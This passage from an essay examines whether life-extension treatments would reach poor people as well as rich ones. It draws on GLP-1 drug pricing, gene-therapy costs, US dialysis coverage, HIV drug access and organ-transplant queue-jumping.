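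Davis suggests measuring how much worse death becomes by multiplying the extra years by a person's chance of getting them. For someone with a 20 per cent chance of 100 more years, death becomes worse by 20 years. He thinks such burdens are probably too small to justify denying the Haves their longer lives.

His conclusion holds even if we count those 20 years as though the person had really lost them. If 100 people each have a 20 per cent chance, the 20 who get the treatment gain 2,000 years in total. The other 80 each suffer a burden of 20 years, which makes 1,600. More generally, if everyone has the same chance p of gaining L years, the average gain and burden per person are:

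gain = pL

burden = (1 − p) × pL

The burden is always smaller than the gain. But under this measure, people with no chance at all have a burden of zero, which is strange. If a subsidy gave them a 20 per cent chance and they then missed out, their deaths would count as worse than if nobody had tried to help. People shut out entirely surely object to having had no chance, and a measure based on their chances can't count that objection.

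Michael Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, describes another harm that is hard to measure in years of life. He argues that rich and poor people find it easier to care about each other's interests because their lives follow a similar course. Both expect to turn 30 and 50, and know roughly what those birthdays mean. If the rich expected to live to 160 and the poor to 80, the rich might come to see the poor as a different kind of creature, and democracy might suffer too. Blake does not consider this a decisive reason to reject life extension. His prediction is also a guess, since no society has had two groups with such different lifespans, but he cites evidence that very wealthy people already tend to blame poverty on the failings of the poor.

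Other critics object to the research itself. Pacific Standard's *The Classist Implications of Life Extension Science* describes a 2007 paper in which Martien Pijnenburg and Carlo Leget start from "unequal death", the gap in lifespan between rich and poor countries. At the time, life expectancy in several African countries was below 40. The charge of levelling down doesn't apply to their argument if governments would otherwise spend the research money on keeping people in poor countries alive, because those people would be better off.

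Some of Davis's critics make the opposite complaint, that he worries too much about a lasting divide. They expect the first gerotherapies to be old, cheap drugs such as rapamycin or the diabetes drug metformin, and they expect anything newer to get cheaper with time.

### Whether prices really fall

Han and de Magalhães (2026) point out in *The ethics case for longevity science* that antibiotics, vaccines, medical scanners and mobile phones were once scarce and expensive, and they see no reason why treatments against ageing should be different. They accept that access may be unequal at first, but think governments should deal with this through subsidies and regulation rather than by stopping research. Wareham replies in Utrecht University's *Will billionaires be immortal?* that the spread of new treatments "tends to be a long journey", that many people die in the meantime, and that large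 gaps often remain.

There is good evidence for both views. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $300 million in 2000 to about $1,000 by 2016 because engineers kept improving the machines. Medicines can also become very cheap once a patent expires and several companies compete. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration calculated that a drug's price typically fell by 39 per cent with one generic manufacturer and by more than 95 per cent with six or more.

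A medicine doesn't become cheap just because it is old. Insulin became much more expensive in the United States while three companies supplied nearly the whole market. Competition also does little to lower prices when most of the cost is skilled labour. Many American clinics compete to offer in vitro fertilisation, but almost fifty years after the first birth from the procedure, a single cycle still costs roughly $15,000 to $20,000.

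Falling prices can also take a long time to reach the poor. American regulators approved a vaccine against hepatitis B in 1981, and the three doses cost about $100. By 2000 only about 30 per cent of the world's infants were getting it. Coverage later passed 80 per cent, after the price had fallen below a dollar a dose and donors had helped poor countries to pay. HIV drugs became cheap faster, but that took campaigning and public money as well as generic manufacturers. A child loses much more by waiting twenty years for a vaccine than by waiting twenty years for a television. Han and de Magalhães are right that prices often fall a very long way, but Wareham is also right about the people who die before that happens.

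### GLP-1 drugs in the United States

The closest current parallel to a gerotherapy may be GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite and blood sugar. Tens of millions of people could benefit, and most would have to take them for years. In a large trial of overweight people with heart disease, semaglutide reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by a fifth.

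The share of American adults taking GLP-1 drugs for weight loss rose from 3 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup surveys reported in *GLP-1 Drug Use Triples In Two Years As American Obesity Rate Falls* (Scott, 2026). Gallup's own account, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (Witters, 2026), adds that 15 per cent had tried them at some point.

The price has fallen too. Novo Nordisk launched semaglutide for weight loss in 2021 at $1,349 a month, and by the end of 2025 it was selling most doses directly to patients for $349. The company cut the price long before its main American patent expires, in about 2032, after Eli Lilly had brought out a rival drug, pharmacies had sold their own copies during the shortage, and the government had pressed both companies for lower prices. Medicare now pays $245 a month under an agreement that ends in December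 2027 (Gounder, 2026, *Do GLP-1 drugs pay for themselves?*). All of these prices are still far above the manufacturing cost of injected semaglutide, which Melissa Barber and colleagues estimated in 2024 at less than $5 a month.

At $349 a month, a year's supply costs $4,188. That is 28 per cent of a full-time worker's yearly pay at the federal minimum wage, so access for poorer people depends on insurance.

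| Who pays | Terms in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patient without cover | About $349 a month for most doses of semaglutide; some drugs can still cost more than $1,000 |
| Medicare, for people over 65 and some disabled people | $50 a month from the patient, if eligible |
| Medicaid, for people on low incomes | Covered for obesity in 13 states, down from 16 in 2025 |
| Employers | Varies, and some are dropping cover for weight loss |

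The Medicare discount on GLP-1 drugs began on 1 July 2026, the first time the programme had covered them for weight loss alone (CBS News, *Medicare to cover GLP-1 drugs for weight loss for the first time*, 2026). Some people with illnesses that the drugs are approved to treat don't qualify, because their ordinary Medicare plan is supposed to cover those uses (Fortiér, *The Medicare GLP-1 Discount Has One Big Catch*, 2026). But the plans seldom do (Millman, *Medicare Plans Rarely Cover Anti-Obesity Drugs for Other FDA-Approved Purposes*, 2026), so a sicker patient can end up paying more than a healthier one.

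Insurance narrows the gap between rich and poor but doesn't close it. Blake cites a 2021 study in which Lauren Eberly and colleagues looked at privately insured Americans with diabetes. Those in areas with typical household incomes above $100,000 had 13 per cent higher odds of taking a GLP-1 drug than those in areas below $50,000. The difference is fairly small, but the study left out everyone without private insurance.

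Employers have a financial reason to stop covering GLP-1 drugs for weight loss. ABC News' *Why some companies may not be offering coverage for GLP-1 weight loss* (2026) quotes experts who call this a "business decision". Miller's *GLP-1s save on health costs if they don't go above this price* (2026) reports that an analysis by the pharmacy company CVS linked the drugs to fewer hospital stays and lower medical costs, but that the savings did not cover the current price. A gerotherapy would make this problem worse, because an employer might pay for a worker's treatment at 45, while the savings from preventing her heart attack at 75 would go to Medicare.

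### Gene therapies that cost millions

Casgevy, the first approved medicine made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, treats sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain and early death. It costs $2.2 million in the United States. Its maker, Vertex, estimates that about 60,000 people in its main markets could be eligible. By the end of September 2025, nearly two years after the first approval, 39 people had received it outside trials.

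The price explains only part of this. Staff first collect stem cells from the patient's blood, often over several visits, and a laboratory then takes up to six months to edit and test them. The patient has chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, to clear the bone marrow, and spends several weeks in hospital after the infusion. About 165 people had started the process by having their cells collected, so more patients were on the way. The American government has negotiated terms under which more than 30 states pay according to how well the treatment works. But a lower price would not shorten the procedure or the hospital stay.

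Zolgensma, which costs about as much, has reached more than 4,000 children. The infusion takes about an hour, and insurers or governments usually pay, since very few parents could. Its price hasn't come down, though. When Novartis launched a version for older patients in late 2025, it charged $2.59 million. A rival can't copy a gene therapy as it would a pill, because it would have to develop its own manufacturing process and run its own trials for a small number of patients who each need one dose. Pfizer priced a haemophilia gene therapy at $3.5 million and withdrew it within a year for lack of demand.

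A gerotherapy would have a far larger market, which should attract rivals, so a pill could follow the GLP-1 drugs and become much cheaper within a decade. If each patient needed a personal batch of edited cells and a month in hospital, the price would more likely resemble Casgevy's.

### The gap in lifespan between rich and poor

Rich people already live much longer than poor people. Congdon (2026), in *The Ethics of Extending Life*, cites a 2016 study in which Raj Chetty and colleagues matched American tax records with death records. The richest 1 per cent of men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent, and the gap for women was about ten years. The gap also widened between 2001 and 2014, as life expectancy rose by more than two years for the richest 5 per cent of men and by about four months for the poorest 5 per cent.

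Blake cites a 2025 US Senate committee report finding that working-class Americans die at least seven years earlier than the wealthy. The 2016 figure was about twice as large because it compared much narrower groups.

Free treatment would not be enough to close the gap. The NHS treats people in England without charge, yet in 2018 to 2020 men in the most deprived tenth of areas had a life expectancy 9.7 years shorter than men in the least deprived tenth. Chetty and colleagues found that poor Americans lived longer in some places than in others, and that the differences were correlated with smoking, obesity and exercise but not significantly with access to medical care. Jordan Weiss, who studies ageing at New York University, told Congdon that even if every treatment were free, patients would still need to make sense of their test results and options. Wealthy people pay someone to do this for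 them. People who grew up around chronic illness may also think they are well when they are not, and so seek help late. Most winners of Pennsylvania's antibody lottery never received a dose, though the doses were free.

A free gerotherapy that everyone took could even widen the gap. If the risk of death doubles every eight years, a difference of 14.6 years means that a poor man has about 3.5 times a rich man's risk at the same age:

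2^(14.6/8) ≈ 3.5

A drug that halved both men's risk would give each about eight more years and leave the gap unchanged. If the drug instead stopped ageing when the rich man's yearly risk of death was 0.4 per cent and the poor man's was 1.4 per cent, the rich man could expect 250 more years (1/0.004) and the poor man about 71 (1/0.014). The gap would be smaller if the treatment also reversed the damage that poverty had done to the poor man's body. But it would not make his job or neighbourhood safer, and even small dangers there would add up over a century or two.

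### What the public expects

In 2013, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 2,000 American adults on treatments that would let people live to at least 120. Two-thirds thought that only wealthy people would have access, while 79 per cent said that everyone who wanted the treatments should be able to get them. Pacific Standard reports that most Americans surveyed also thought the people who got life extension would "feel superior" to those who didn't.

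In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of respondents said they would decline life extension themselves. Davis suspects that some objected to the injustice of it, and writes in ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension* that many people who don't want longer lives don't want anyone else to have them either. Fear of a long and sickly old age probably matters too. Congdon describes another survey in which nearly 80 per cent of 1,000 Americans said they would like to live to 120 if they were guaranteed to stay healthy in body and mind. Far fewer wanted to without that guarantee.

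Pew's respondents disliked the idea of a treatment only for the rich. But Pew did not ask whether they would let the rich go first if that brought the treatment to everyone else sooner. People's answers would probably depend on the length of the wait, because most 70-year-olds would survive five years but almost none would survive 35.

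## Public payment for everyone who needs treatment

Governments have largely ended two deadly shortages by paying for treatment. In 1972 the US Congress agreed to cover kidney failure treatment for nearly every American, and in 2002 rich countries began paying for HIV drugs in poor ones. Both shortages were due to a lack of money, so more funding quickly meant more patients were treated. A government might also pay for a gerotherapy, but it would be paying for most of the adult population.

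### How Congress came to pay for dialysis

By 1972 about 10,000 Americans were on dialysis, and other states had committees like Seattle's to choose patients. John Bower, who opened Mississippi's first dialysis unit, remembered choosing a 29-year-old salesman with two small sons over a 19-year-old music student (Ulrich, Oates and colleagues, 2023, *The 50th Anniversary of the Implementation of PL 92-603*). In South Carolina an estimated five people died without treatment for every one who got it, and patients held fish fries to pay for their supplies.

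On 4 November 1971 Shep Glazer, a 43-year-old dialysis patient with two children, testified before the House Ways and Means Committee, which handled taxes and Medicare. He had lost his job as a salesman after taking on extra work to pay for the treatment. "Wouldn't you want to see your children grow up?" he asked. Then he underwent dialysis in front of the few members present.

The newspapers made this famous, but the common belief that it persuaded Congress is a myth, according to Rettig (1991) in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*. The session lasted perhaps five minutes, because Glazer's heart began to race dangerously and the doctor clamped the blood lines. The National Kidney Foundation, which had been lobbying Congress for years, had tried to talk him out of it because it feared he would die there. The committee's health adviser recalled that the parent of a child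 with haemophilia made a far greater impression than Glazer did.

Glazer may still have had some influence. A month later the committee's chairman, Wilbur Mills, who rarely sponsored bills, introduced one to pay for kidney treatment. But dying people had also been telephoning Mills for help, and it bothered him to be drawn into decisions about who lived.

The law that passed was a late addition to a huge social security bill. Senator Vance Hartke of Indiana proposed it on Saturday 30 September 1972, without Senate hearings. The Senate approved it 52 to 3 after about 30 minutes of debate, with 45 senators absent. Two weeks later, negotiators from the two houses met to reconcile their bills. The Senate wanted Medicare to cover some prescription drugs for older people, and Mills indicated that the House would consider the kidney amendment if the Senate dropped the drug coverage. At about nine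 on a Saturday evening he said, "I have the greatest sympathy for those people; what does it cost?" He looked at figures on a piece of notepaper and chose a three-month waiting period, and the others nodded.

Section 299I of the Social Security Amendments of 1972 declared people who needed dialysis or a kidney transplant to be disabled. This entitled them to Medicare at any age if they, a spouse or a parent had paid enough into social security. Coverage began in July 1973 and extended to more than 90 per cent of the population. Those left out included many unauthorised immigrants, who in some states can still get dialysis only as emergency care.

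### Why the forecasts were too low

Hartke told the Senate that the amendment would cost about $75 million in its first full year and $250 million a year after four years. His figures came largely from people campaigning for treatment, who expected dialysis to get cheaper. The government's actuaries, who had about a day to prepare an estimate, privately estimated that the first year would cost between $100 million and $500 million and expected the cost to rise to several times that. Ulrich and colleagues report a forecast that the number of patients would level off at about 40,000 by 1977.

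It never levelled off. The table uses Sanford's figures up to 2007. The 2023 patient count comes from the CDC's *Chronic Kidney Disease in the United States* (2026), and the 2023 spending figure comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *Research Progress and Critical Challenges of Bioartificial Kidneys in Renal Replacement Therapy* (2026).

| Year | Patients | Medicare spending on them |
|---|---|---|
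| 1974 | 16,000 | $229 million |
| 1988 | 135,000 | $3.0 billion |
| 2007 | 437,000 | $23.9 billion |
| 2023 | 831,000, including some not on Medicare | $55.3 billion |

In 2023, people with kidney failure accounted for nearly 6 per cent of Medicare's spending on patient care, although they make up fewer than 1 per cent of the people it covers, according to *Value‐Based Model for Vascular Access Management in the End‐Stage Kidney Disease Population*.

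The forecasters' main mistake was to count only the kinds of patients doctors already accepted. Once money was available, doctors took older and sicker people. The Institute of Medicine's *Kidney Failure and the Federal Government* (1991) reports that the share of new patients who were elderly rose from 24 per cent in 1978 to 38 per cent in 1988, and the share with diabetes from 21 to 35 per cent. In the 1960s a government committee had expected fewer than 40 suitable new patients a year per million Americans, but in 2023 there were about 390 new patients per million.

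A similar surprise followed in Thailand, which in 2022 began letting patients in its public insurance scheme choose their type of dialysis. The number on dialysis grew from about 52,000 to 72,000 by September 2024, according to *Outcomes and Trade-offs of Thailand’s 2022 Patient-Choice Dialysis Policy Reform*.

Total spending rose because new patients kept joining and treatment kept them alive. In 2023, 831,000 people were under treatment, more than six times the number who start in a year. Rising prices were not the main problem, at least in the early decades. After inflation, Medicare's spending per patient fell from about $14,300 in 1974 to $9,600 in 1988. As the main buyer, Medicare could pay clinics the same $138 per session for ten years and then cut the rate.

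Dialysis is no longer scarce. *Outpatient dialysis services* (2026), a report by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, finds enough capacity to meet demand. It counts about 7,600 centres, three-quarters of them run by two companies. Section 299I paid for transplants on the same terms as dialysis, but about 90,000 people were still waiting for a kidney in November 2024, according to the NIDDK's *Kidney Disease Statistics for the United States*.

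### Why other diseases did not get the same cover

While the amendment was taking shape, Jay Constantine, a senior Senate aide, asked why Congress should favour kidney patients over people with cancer. His colleague James Mongan, a doctor, answered that kidney failure was the one case in which lack of money was the only obstacle to survival. Mongan also suggested treating kidney coverage as a trial run for insurance against all very expensive illness.

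Mongan's argument had some merit, because no amount of money would have saved most people with advanced cancer in 1972. But it should also have helped people with haemophilia, since concentrated clotting factor was already preventing deaths at a price few families could afford. One difference was that the National Kidney Foundation had hired a former Senate aide as its Washington representative in 1969, and he had spent three years getting to know influential people.

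Timing also mattered. The same bill extended Medicare to disabled people under 65, so its sponsors could add kidney patients by calling them disabled. Many in Congress expected to pass some form of national health insurance within a few years, which would have ended the special treatment of one disease. No such insurance passed, and Mongan later called the kidney law "the last train out of the station".

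The programme's cost then discouraged Congress from repeating it. Sanford reports failed attempts to give similar cover to people with HIV and to those needing other transplants. Rettig concludes that favouring kidney patients was, in retrospect, unfair to people with comparable claims. That seems right, but if Congress had refused to pay for dialysis until it could help everyone, thousands of kidney patients would have died without any benefit to the others.

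### How HIV drugs became affordable

In 1996 doctors showed that three drugs taken together could stop HIV from multiplying. American deaths from AIDS fell by nearly half the following year. But a year's supply cost $10,000 to $15,000, and most infected people lived in Africa. At the end of 2002 only about 50,000 of the roughly four million Africans who urgently needed treatment were getting it.

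The price fell before the large sums of public money arrived. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year and to governments for $600. Cipla could copy the drugs because Indian law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. Two months later, after protests around the world, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made it easier to import cheaper medicines.

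Many governments still feared that buying copies would break trade rules. In November 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization, meeting in Doha, declared that its patent agreement should not prevent them from protecting public health. They confirmed that a government could license a manufacturer to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. This was little help to countries with no drug factories, so in 2003 the members agreed on a way for them to import copies.

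Even $350 was many times what the poorest countries spent per person on all health care. The Global Fund, which pools donations to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, began work in 2002. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed PEPFAR, an American programme to spend $15 billion over five years and treat two million people. He pointed out that the yearly cost of the drugs had fallen from $12,000 to under $300. At that price, drugs for two million people would cost less than $600 million a year instead of $24 billion.

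| Year | Typical lowest price of a year's first-choice drugs | People on treatment worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | More than $10,000 | Under 1 million |
| 2005 | About $150 | About 2 million |
| 2010 | Under $200 | Nearly 8 million |
| 2024 | Under $45 | 31.6 million |

The price rose slightly between 2005 and 2010 because patients moved to better drugs with fewer side effects. By 2024, more than three-quarters of people with HIV were on treatment.

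### Deaths during the delay

More than ten million people died of AIDS between 1997 and 2003, when effective drugs existed but few poor people could get them. Nobody could have saved all of them, since many lived far from any clinic that could test for the virus. A narrower estimate for South Africa is more informative. In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the country's treatment programme from 2000 to 2005 with what they thought it could have achieved, judging partly by neighbouring Botswana and Namibia. They concluded that the government's delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

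Government policy contributed more to those deaths than price did. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government restricted drugs even when companies offered them free. Campaigners had to go to court to get public hospitals to provide nevirapine, which helps prevent mothers from infecting their babies. The estimate depends on how fast a willing government could have trained staff and opened clinics, but even half as many deaths would be terrible.

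### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the new American administration froze foreign aid, including PEPFAR. It soon made an exception for life-saving treatment, but many clinics had already closed or laid off staff, and funding was slow to resume. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, estimated that if American support ended permanently and nobody replaced it, about four million more people would die of AIDS by 2029.

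That worst case did not happen in the first year. Most patients kept getting their drugs, partly because some governments, including South Africa's, found extra money. Prevention suffered far more: UNAIDS estimated that 2.5 million people who had been taking drugs to avoid infection in 2024 lost access to them in 2025. It also reported that fewer people were starting treatment in 13 countries. In November 2025 donors pledged $11.3 billion of the $18 billion the Global Fund had requested for its next three years. The United States also began signing agreements for recipient countries to take over more of the cost from 2026. Many of the deaths caused by the funding cuts would come years later, because untreated HIV usually takes about a decade to kill.

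American dialysis patients have been better protected because Section 299I gave them a legal right to treatment. Mills's own bill of December 1971 would have made kidney care depend on whatever money Congress set aside for it, as PEPFAR's treatment does. The difference would matter a great deal for a gerotherapy that people had to keep taking. Without a legal right to it, someone who started at 60 and expected to live to 145 would need 42 successive Congresses to keep funding it.

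### What made universal payment possible

Dialysis and HIV drugs shared several conditions that a gerotherapy might or might not meet.

| Condition | Dialysis in 1972 | HIV drugs in 2001–2003 | A gerotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patients | People who would die within weeks | People with a positive test | Nearly every adult, most of them years from death |
| Organised campaigners | National Kidney Foundation and patients' groups | Patients and doctors in many countries | Small groups now, perhaps much larger ones later |
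| Known cost per patient | About $20,000 a year | $350 a year and falling | Unknown |
| A producer able to make more | Makers of dialysis machines | Indian drug companies | Likely for a pill, much slower for personal gene therapy |
| A payer | Medicare | Global Fund and PEPFAR | Possible in rich countries, doubtful in poor ones |

Other cases suggest that most of these conditions matter, although two successes cannot prove that every one is necessary. Older British kidney patients could not easily campaign for dialysis because doctors seldom told them that money was the reason for refusal. People who need a donated kidney have campaigners and a payer, but kidneys cannot be manufactured. Insulin is cheap to make, but many people go without it because neither they nor their government can pay for a reliable supply.

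A campaign for a gerotherapy would have trouble finding a witness as compelling as Shep Glazer. A healthy woman of 60 could tell a committee only that her risk of dying that year was about 1 per cent and that treatment would lower it. But few of the senators who voted in 1972 expected their own kidneys to fail, whereas nearly all their successors, their successors' parents and most of their voters could expect to benefit from a gerotherapy.

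This would make public payment popular but also far more expensive. The 831,000 Americans being treated for kidney failure are about one in 400 of the population. With a gerotherapy, officials would know the number of possible patients in advance from the census, but they could still badly underestimate how many would want it or how long each would need it.

In poor countries, the missing condition is someone to pay. If life-extension treatment cost $45 per person a year, the price of the cheapest HIV drug combination, treating one billion adults would cost $45 billion a year. Global health aid totaled about $39 billion in 2025, and that money also had to pay for vaccines, malaria nets and HIV drugs.

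### A budget for the United States

The CDC counts 37 million adults with chronic kidney disease in the United States, or 14 per cent of all adults, which implies an adult population of about 264 million. MedPAC (2025) puts personal health care spending in 2023 at $4.1 trillion, including $956 billion from Medicare.

Suppose a gerotherapy is a daily pill that costs either $350 or $4,188 a year. The low price is what Cipla asked for HIV drugs in 2001, and the high price is what semaglutide costs most Americans without insurance.

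| Who gets the pill | At $350 a year | At $4,188 a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 264 million adults | $92 billion, 2% of health spending | $1.1 trillion, 27% |
| About 60 million people aged 65 and over | $21 billion, 0.5% | $251 billion, 6% |

At the low price, the government could treat every adult for less than twice what Medicare spends on kidney failure. At the high price, the pill would cost more than all of Medicare. Congress would then probably limit it to older people, even if it worked better when started at 40. If treatment cost as much as kidney care, roughly $66,500 a person each year, treating all adults would cost $17.6 trillion a year, more than four times current health spending.

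The government would have good reason to bargain hard, since each extra dollar in the daily price would add $96 billion a year to the cost of treating all adults. It could also pay a fixed fee for unlimited access instead of paying for each pill. In 2015 Australia agreed to pay about A$1 billion over five years for drugs that cure hepatitis C, with no limit on the number of patients. The companies knew what they would earn, and the government had no financial reason to ration the drugs. This could work well for a patented pill that is cheap to make, but it would not work for a gene therapy that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to prepare for each person.

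### Savings on disease and the cost of pensions

A gerotherapy could pay for part of itself by preventing heart disease, cancer and dementia. People aged 65 and over account for about 37 per cent of American spending on personal health care, or $1.5 trillion a year. If the pill cut this spending by a fifth, it would save about $300 billion a year. That is three times the cost of treating every adult at the low price, but only about a quarter of the cost at the high price.

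Much of this saving might be temporary, because people who avoid a heart attack at 75 may need expensive care for something else at 90. In 2008 Pieter van Baal and colleagues estimated the health costs of Dutch people from age 20 until death. Smokers cost about €220,000 each, while people who neither smoked nor were obese cost about €281,000, mainly because they lived longer. A gerotherapy might do better, since it could postpone all the diseases of old age and perhaps shorten the period of illness before death. But nobody should promise Congress that it will pay for itself. Dialysis campaigners came close to making that promise when they predicted that patients would go back to work.

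Pensions could cost more than the treatment. The average retired American worker receives about $24,000 a year from Social Security. If the pill added eight years of life and the retirement age stayed the same, each person would collect about $192,000 more. Taking the pill from age 20 to 93 would cost about $26,000 at the low price and about $306,000 at the high one. In 2013, Dana Goldman and colleagues modelled a much smaller gain of about two years. They found that slower ageing would be worth trillions of dollars to Americans but would greatly increase Social Security spending unless the government raised the age at which people could claim.

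Someone who starts work at 22, retires at 67 and dies at 85 works for 45 years and draws a pension for 18, a ratio of two and a half to one. To keep the same ratio, a person who lived to 93 would have to retire at nearly 73. A person who lived to 145 would have to work until about 110 and would then have 35 years of retirement.

Healthy people might be able to work longer, but a government would find it hard to require them to. When France raised its minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023, more than a million people marched in protest on a single day, and parliament suspended the change two years later. Congress could instead pay for the treatment only for people who agreed to claim their pensions later. That would be reasonable for an office worker who felt 40 at 75, but much harder on a roofer whose knees the treatment had not repaired, or on anyone employers thought too old to hire.

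## Enforcing the rules against rich and powerful patients

A government that promised everyone a gerotherapy would still have to treat people in some order until manufacturers could make enough, and some patients would try to get treated before their turn. The public often suspects rich and famous patients of doing this, and records sometimes prove it. More often, they show that the patient followed rules that happened to favour people with money.

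### Mickey Mantle and the question of proof

Mickey Mantle, one of America's most famous baseball players, entered a Dallas hospital in May 1995 with liver cancer, hepatitis C and a liver scarred by decades of heavy drinking. Doctors put him on the transplant waiting list on 6 June and gave him a new liver two days later, when many patients waited months. His surgeons said they had not known that the cancer had already spread, and he died in August. Many Americans concluded that his fame had put him at the front of the queue.

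But a short wait is poor evidence of favouritism. Under the rules at the time, livers went first to the sickest patients nearby, who often got one within days or died. The local organ bank said that nobody in its area with Mantle's blood type was sicker. To prove favouritism, a critic would need the ranked list for that liver, showing a suitable patient above Mantle, and no such evidence has come to light.

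A weaker suspicion remains about the doctors' earlier decision to put a man with cancer and a history of drinking on the list at all. They may have been more hopeful about a national hero than about a stranger. Outsiders can check a ranking much more easily than they can check that judgement.

In 2003 St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles accepted a liver in the name of a patient near the top of the waiting list who was out of the country, then gave it to a Saudi man who was 52nd. Staff falsified records to hide the switch, and the Saudi embassy paid $339,000 for the operation. The hospital admitted all this in 2005 and closed its liver programme. The records prove that staff broke the order of the waiting list, but not that they did it for the money.

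Doctors also bend the rules for patients who are neither rich nor famous. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* refers to many examples of this in the United States and Europe, and describes doctors as torn between loyalty to their own patients and a duty to share organs fairly. The German doctors who reported dialysis that never took place moved their own patients ahead of other hospitals' patients. If doctors will do this for ordinary patients, a scheme can't rely on their honesty when a patient offers to pay for a new hospital wing.

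### Steve Jobs and patients on several lists

Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, lived in California but got a new liver in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2009. The hospital first told a newspaper that he was not a patient there, but later confirmed the transplant with his permission (Elmer-DeWitt, 2009, *Steve Jobs*). *Liver transplant for Apple CEO turns spotlight on organ system inequities* (O'Reilly, 2009) quotes his surgeon as saying that Jobs had the highest liver score of anyone with his blood type when the organ became available.

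If that is right, nobody in Memphis moved him up the list. His advantage was that he could join it. American patients may register at several hospitals, and O'Reilly reports that the median wait for a man of Jobs's age was 543 days in the region around Memphis, about a third of the wait in California. Suppose that a patient's daily chance of an offer stays constant and that the two lists are independent. The daily chances then add together, and the median wait for someone on both lists is:

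1 / (1/543 + 1/1,629) ≈ 407 days

On the Californian list alone, the wait would be 1,629 days. But to join a second list, patients have to complete another medical evaluation and be able to reach a distant hospital within hours of a call, which Jobs could do by private jet. Medicaid often won't pay for poorer patients' treatment in another state.

*Ethical Evaluation of Multiple Listing* (Vosteen and Fox, 2023), a paper for the national transplant network, reports that 4.8 per cent of kidney patients on several lists had Medicaid, compared with 13.2 per cent of those on one. Patients on several lists also got transplants at a higher rate. Medical Xpress (2015) describes a study of records from 2000 to 2013 that found such patients were wealthier and less likely to die while waiting. Some of that difference may be because people well enough to travel were healthier to begin with, but part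 of it must come from having a second chance of an offer.

The network's ethics committee proposed letting only hard-to-match patients register at several hospitals. Most professional societies that commented objected, largely because the limit would restrict patients' freedom, while patients and the general public were more supportive. The committee then withdrew its recommendation. In May 2026 the network reissued its advice to patients about registering at several hospitals without changing the content, according to HRSA (2026), the federal agency that oversees transplants.

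The ethicist Arthur Caplan told O'Reilly that multiple listing was "inherently unfair" and should stop. But a ban would also hurt patients whose local hospital serves them badly. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) describes Katherine Screws, who lost her small intestine in a car crash. Her hospital predicted a six-month wait. Nearly three years later, she learned that hospitals differ widely in which organs they accept, flew across the country to another hospital and had a transplant within weeks. A better reform would be to pay for poorer patients' travel and second evaluations, so that more people could seek a transplant at another hospital, as Jobs and Screws did.

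### Transplants abroad

Patients can also go to a country where the rules are weaker. A 2007 article in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin* estimated that about 5 per cent of organ recipients in 2005 had bought their organs abroad. The sellers were usually poor.

In 2008 doctors and officials from 78 countries met in Istanbul and condemned the organ trade and any travel for transplants that leaves a country unable to treat its own patients. The Istanbul Declaration is not a law, so its effect depends on what each government does. Israel let insurers pay for kidneys bought abroad until a 2008 law stopped them. The number of Israelis who got kidneys abroad fell from 155 in 2006 to 35 in 2011. Many of the buyers had evidently relied on insurance, but cutting it off would not stop a millionaire who could pay in cash.

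In China the state controlled the supply. A deputy health minister acknowledged in 2005 that most transplanted organs came from executed prisoners. One transplant centre advertised kidneys to foreigners for $62,000 and promised them within weeks. Hospitals elsewhere could not promise this because they didn't know when a donor would die. China restricted transplants for foreigners in 2007 and announced that it would stop using prisoners' organs from 2015.

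Outsiders have not been able to confirm that it stopped. In 2019 Matthew Robertson and colleagues showed that China's official figures for voluntary donations followed a simple mathematical curve so closely that somebody had probably invented them. That year an unofficial tribunal in London concluded that China had killed members of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong for their organs, which the Chinese government denies. China has admitted using organs from executed prisoners, but the later accusations rest on indirect evidence. Either way, patients and foreign doctors had no independent authority in China to complain to.

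### American organs offered out of sequence

Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan, was first on the list for an excellent kidney in April 2024. But the regional organisation handling the kidney, one of 55 that collect and distribute organs, let an Illinois hospital choose the recipient. The hospital gave it to a man in his forties who was 3,557 places lower on the list and had waited less than six months. The New York Times reported the case in an investigation that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025).

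The reporters found that officials had skipped patients in nearly 20 per cent of transplants from dead donors in 2024, about six times the rate of a few years earlier. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when they were offered one of these organs. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after being passed over near the top of a list. The network's oversight committee closed more than 99.5 per cent of the cases it reviewed without action.

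The main cause seems to have been pressure to place more organs. In 2020 regulators decided to grade the regional organisations and, from 2026, to dismiss the worst performers. Offering a kidney to one cooperative hospital is much quicker than phoning a series of doctors who may refuse it. AOPO, the regional organisations' association, calls these placements "rescue pathways" that save organs from going to waste.

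*Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) discusses a study that tested this defence by comparing two kidneys from the same donor. If officials skipped patients only because a kidney was hard to place, the donor's other kidney would usually be hard to place too. But in half the cases, officials placed one kidney in the normal order and the other outside it. In 2020, they had typically offered the second kidney in these cases to 392 patients before leaving the list, but in 2024 they had offered it to only 27. People who got the kidney placed out of order were more likely to have private insurance (29.1 per cent, compared with 23.0) and to be white or Asian.

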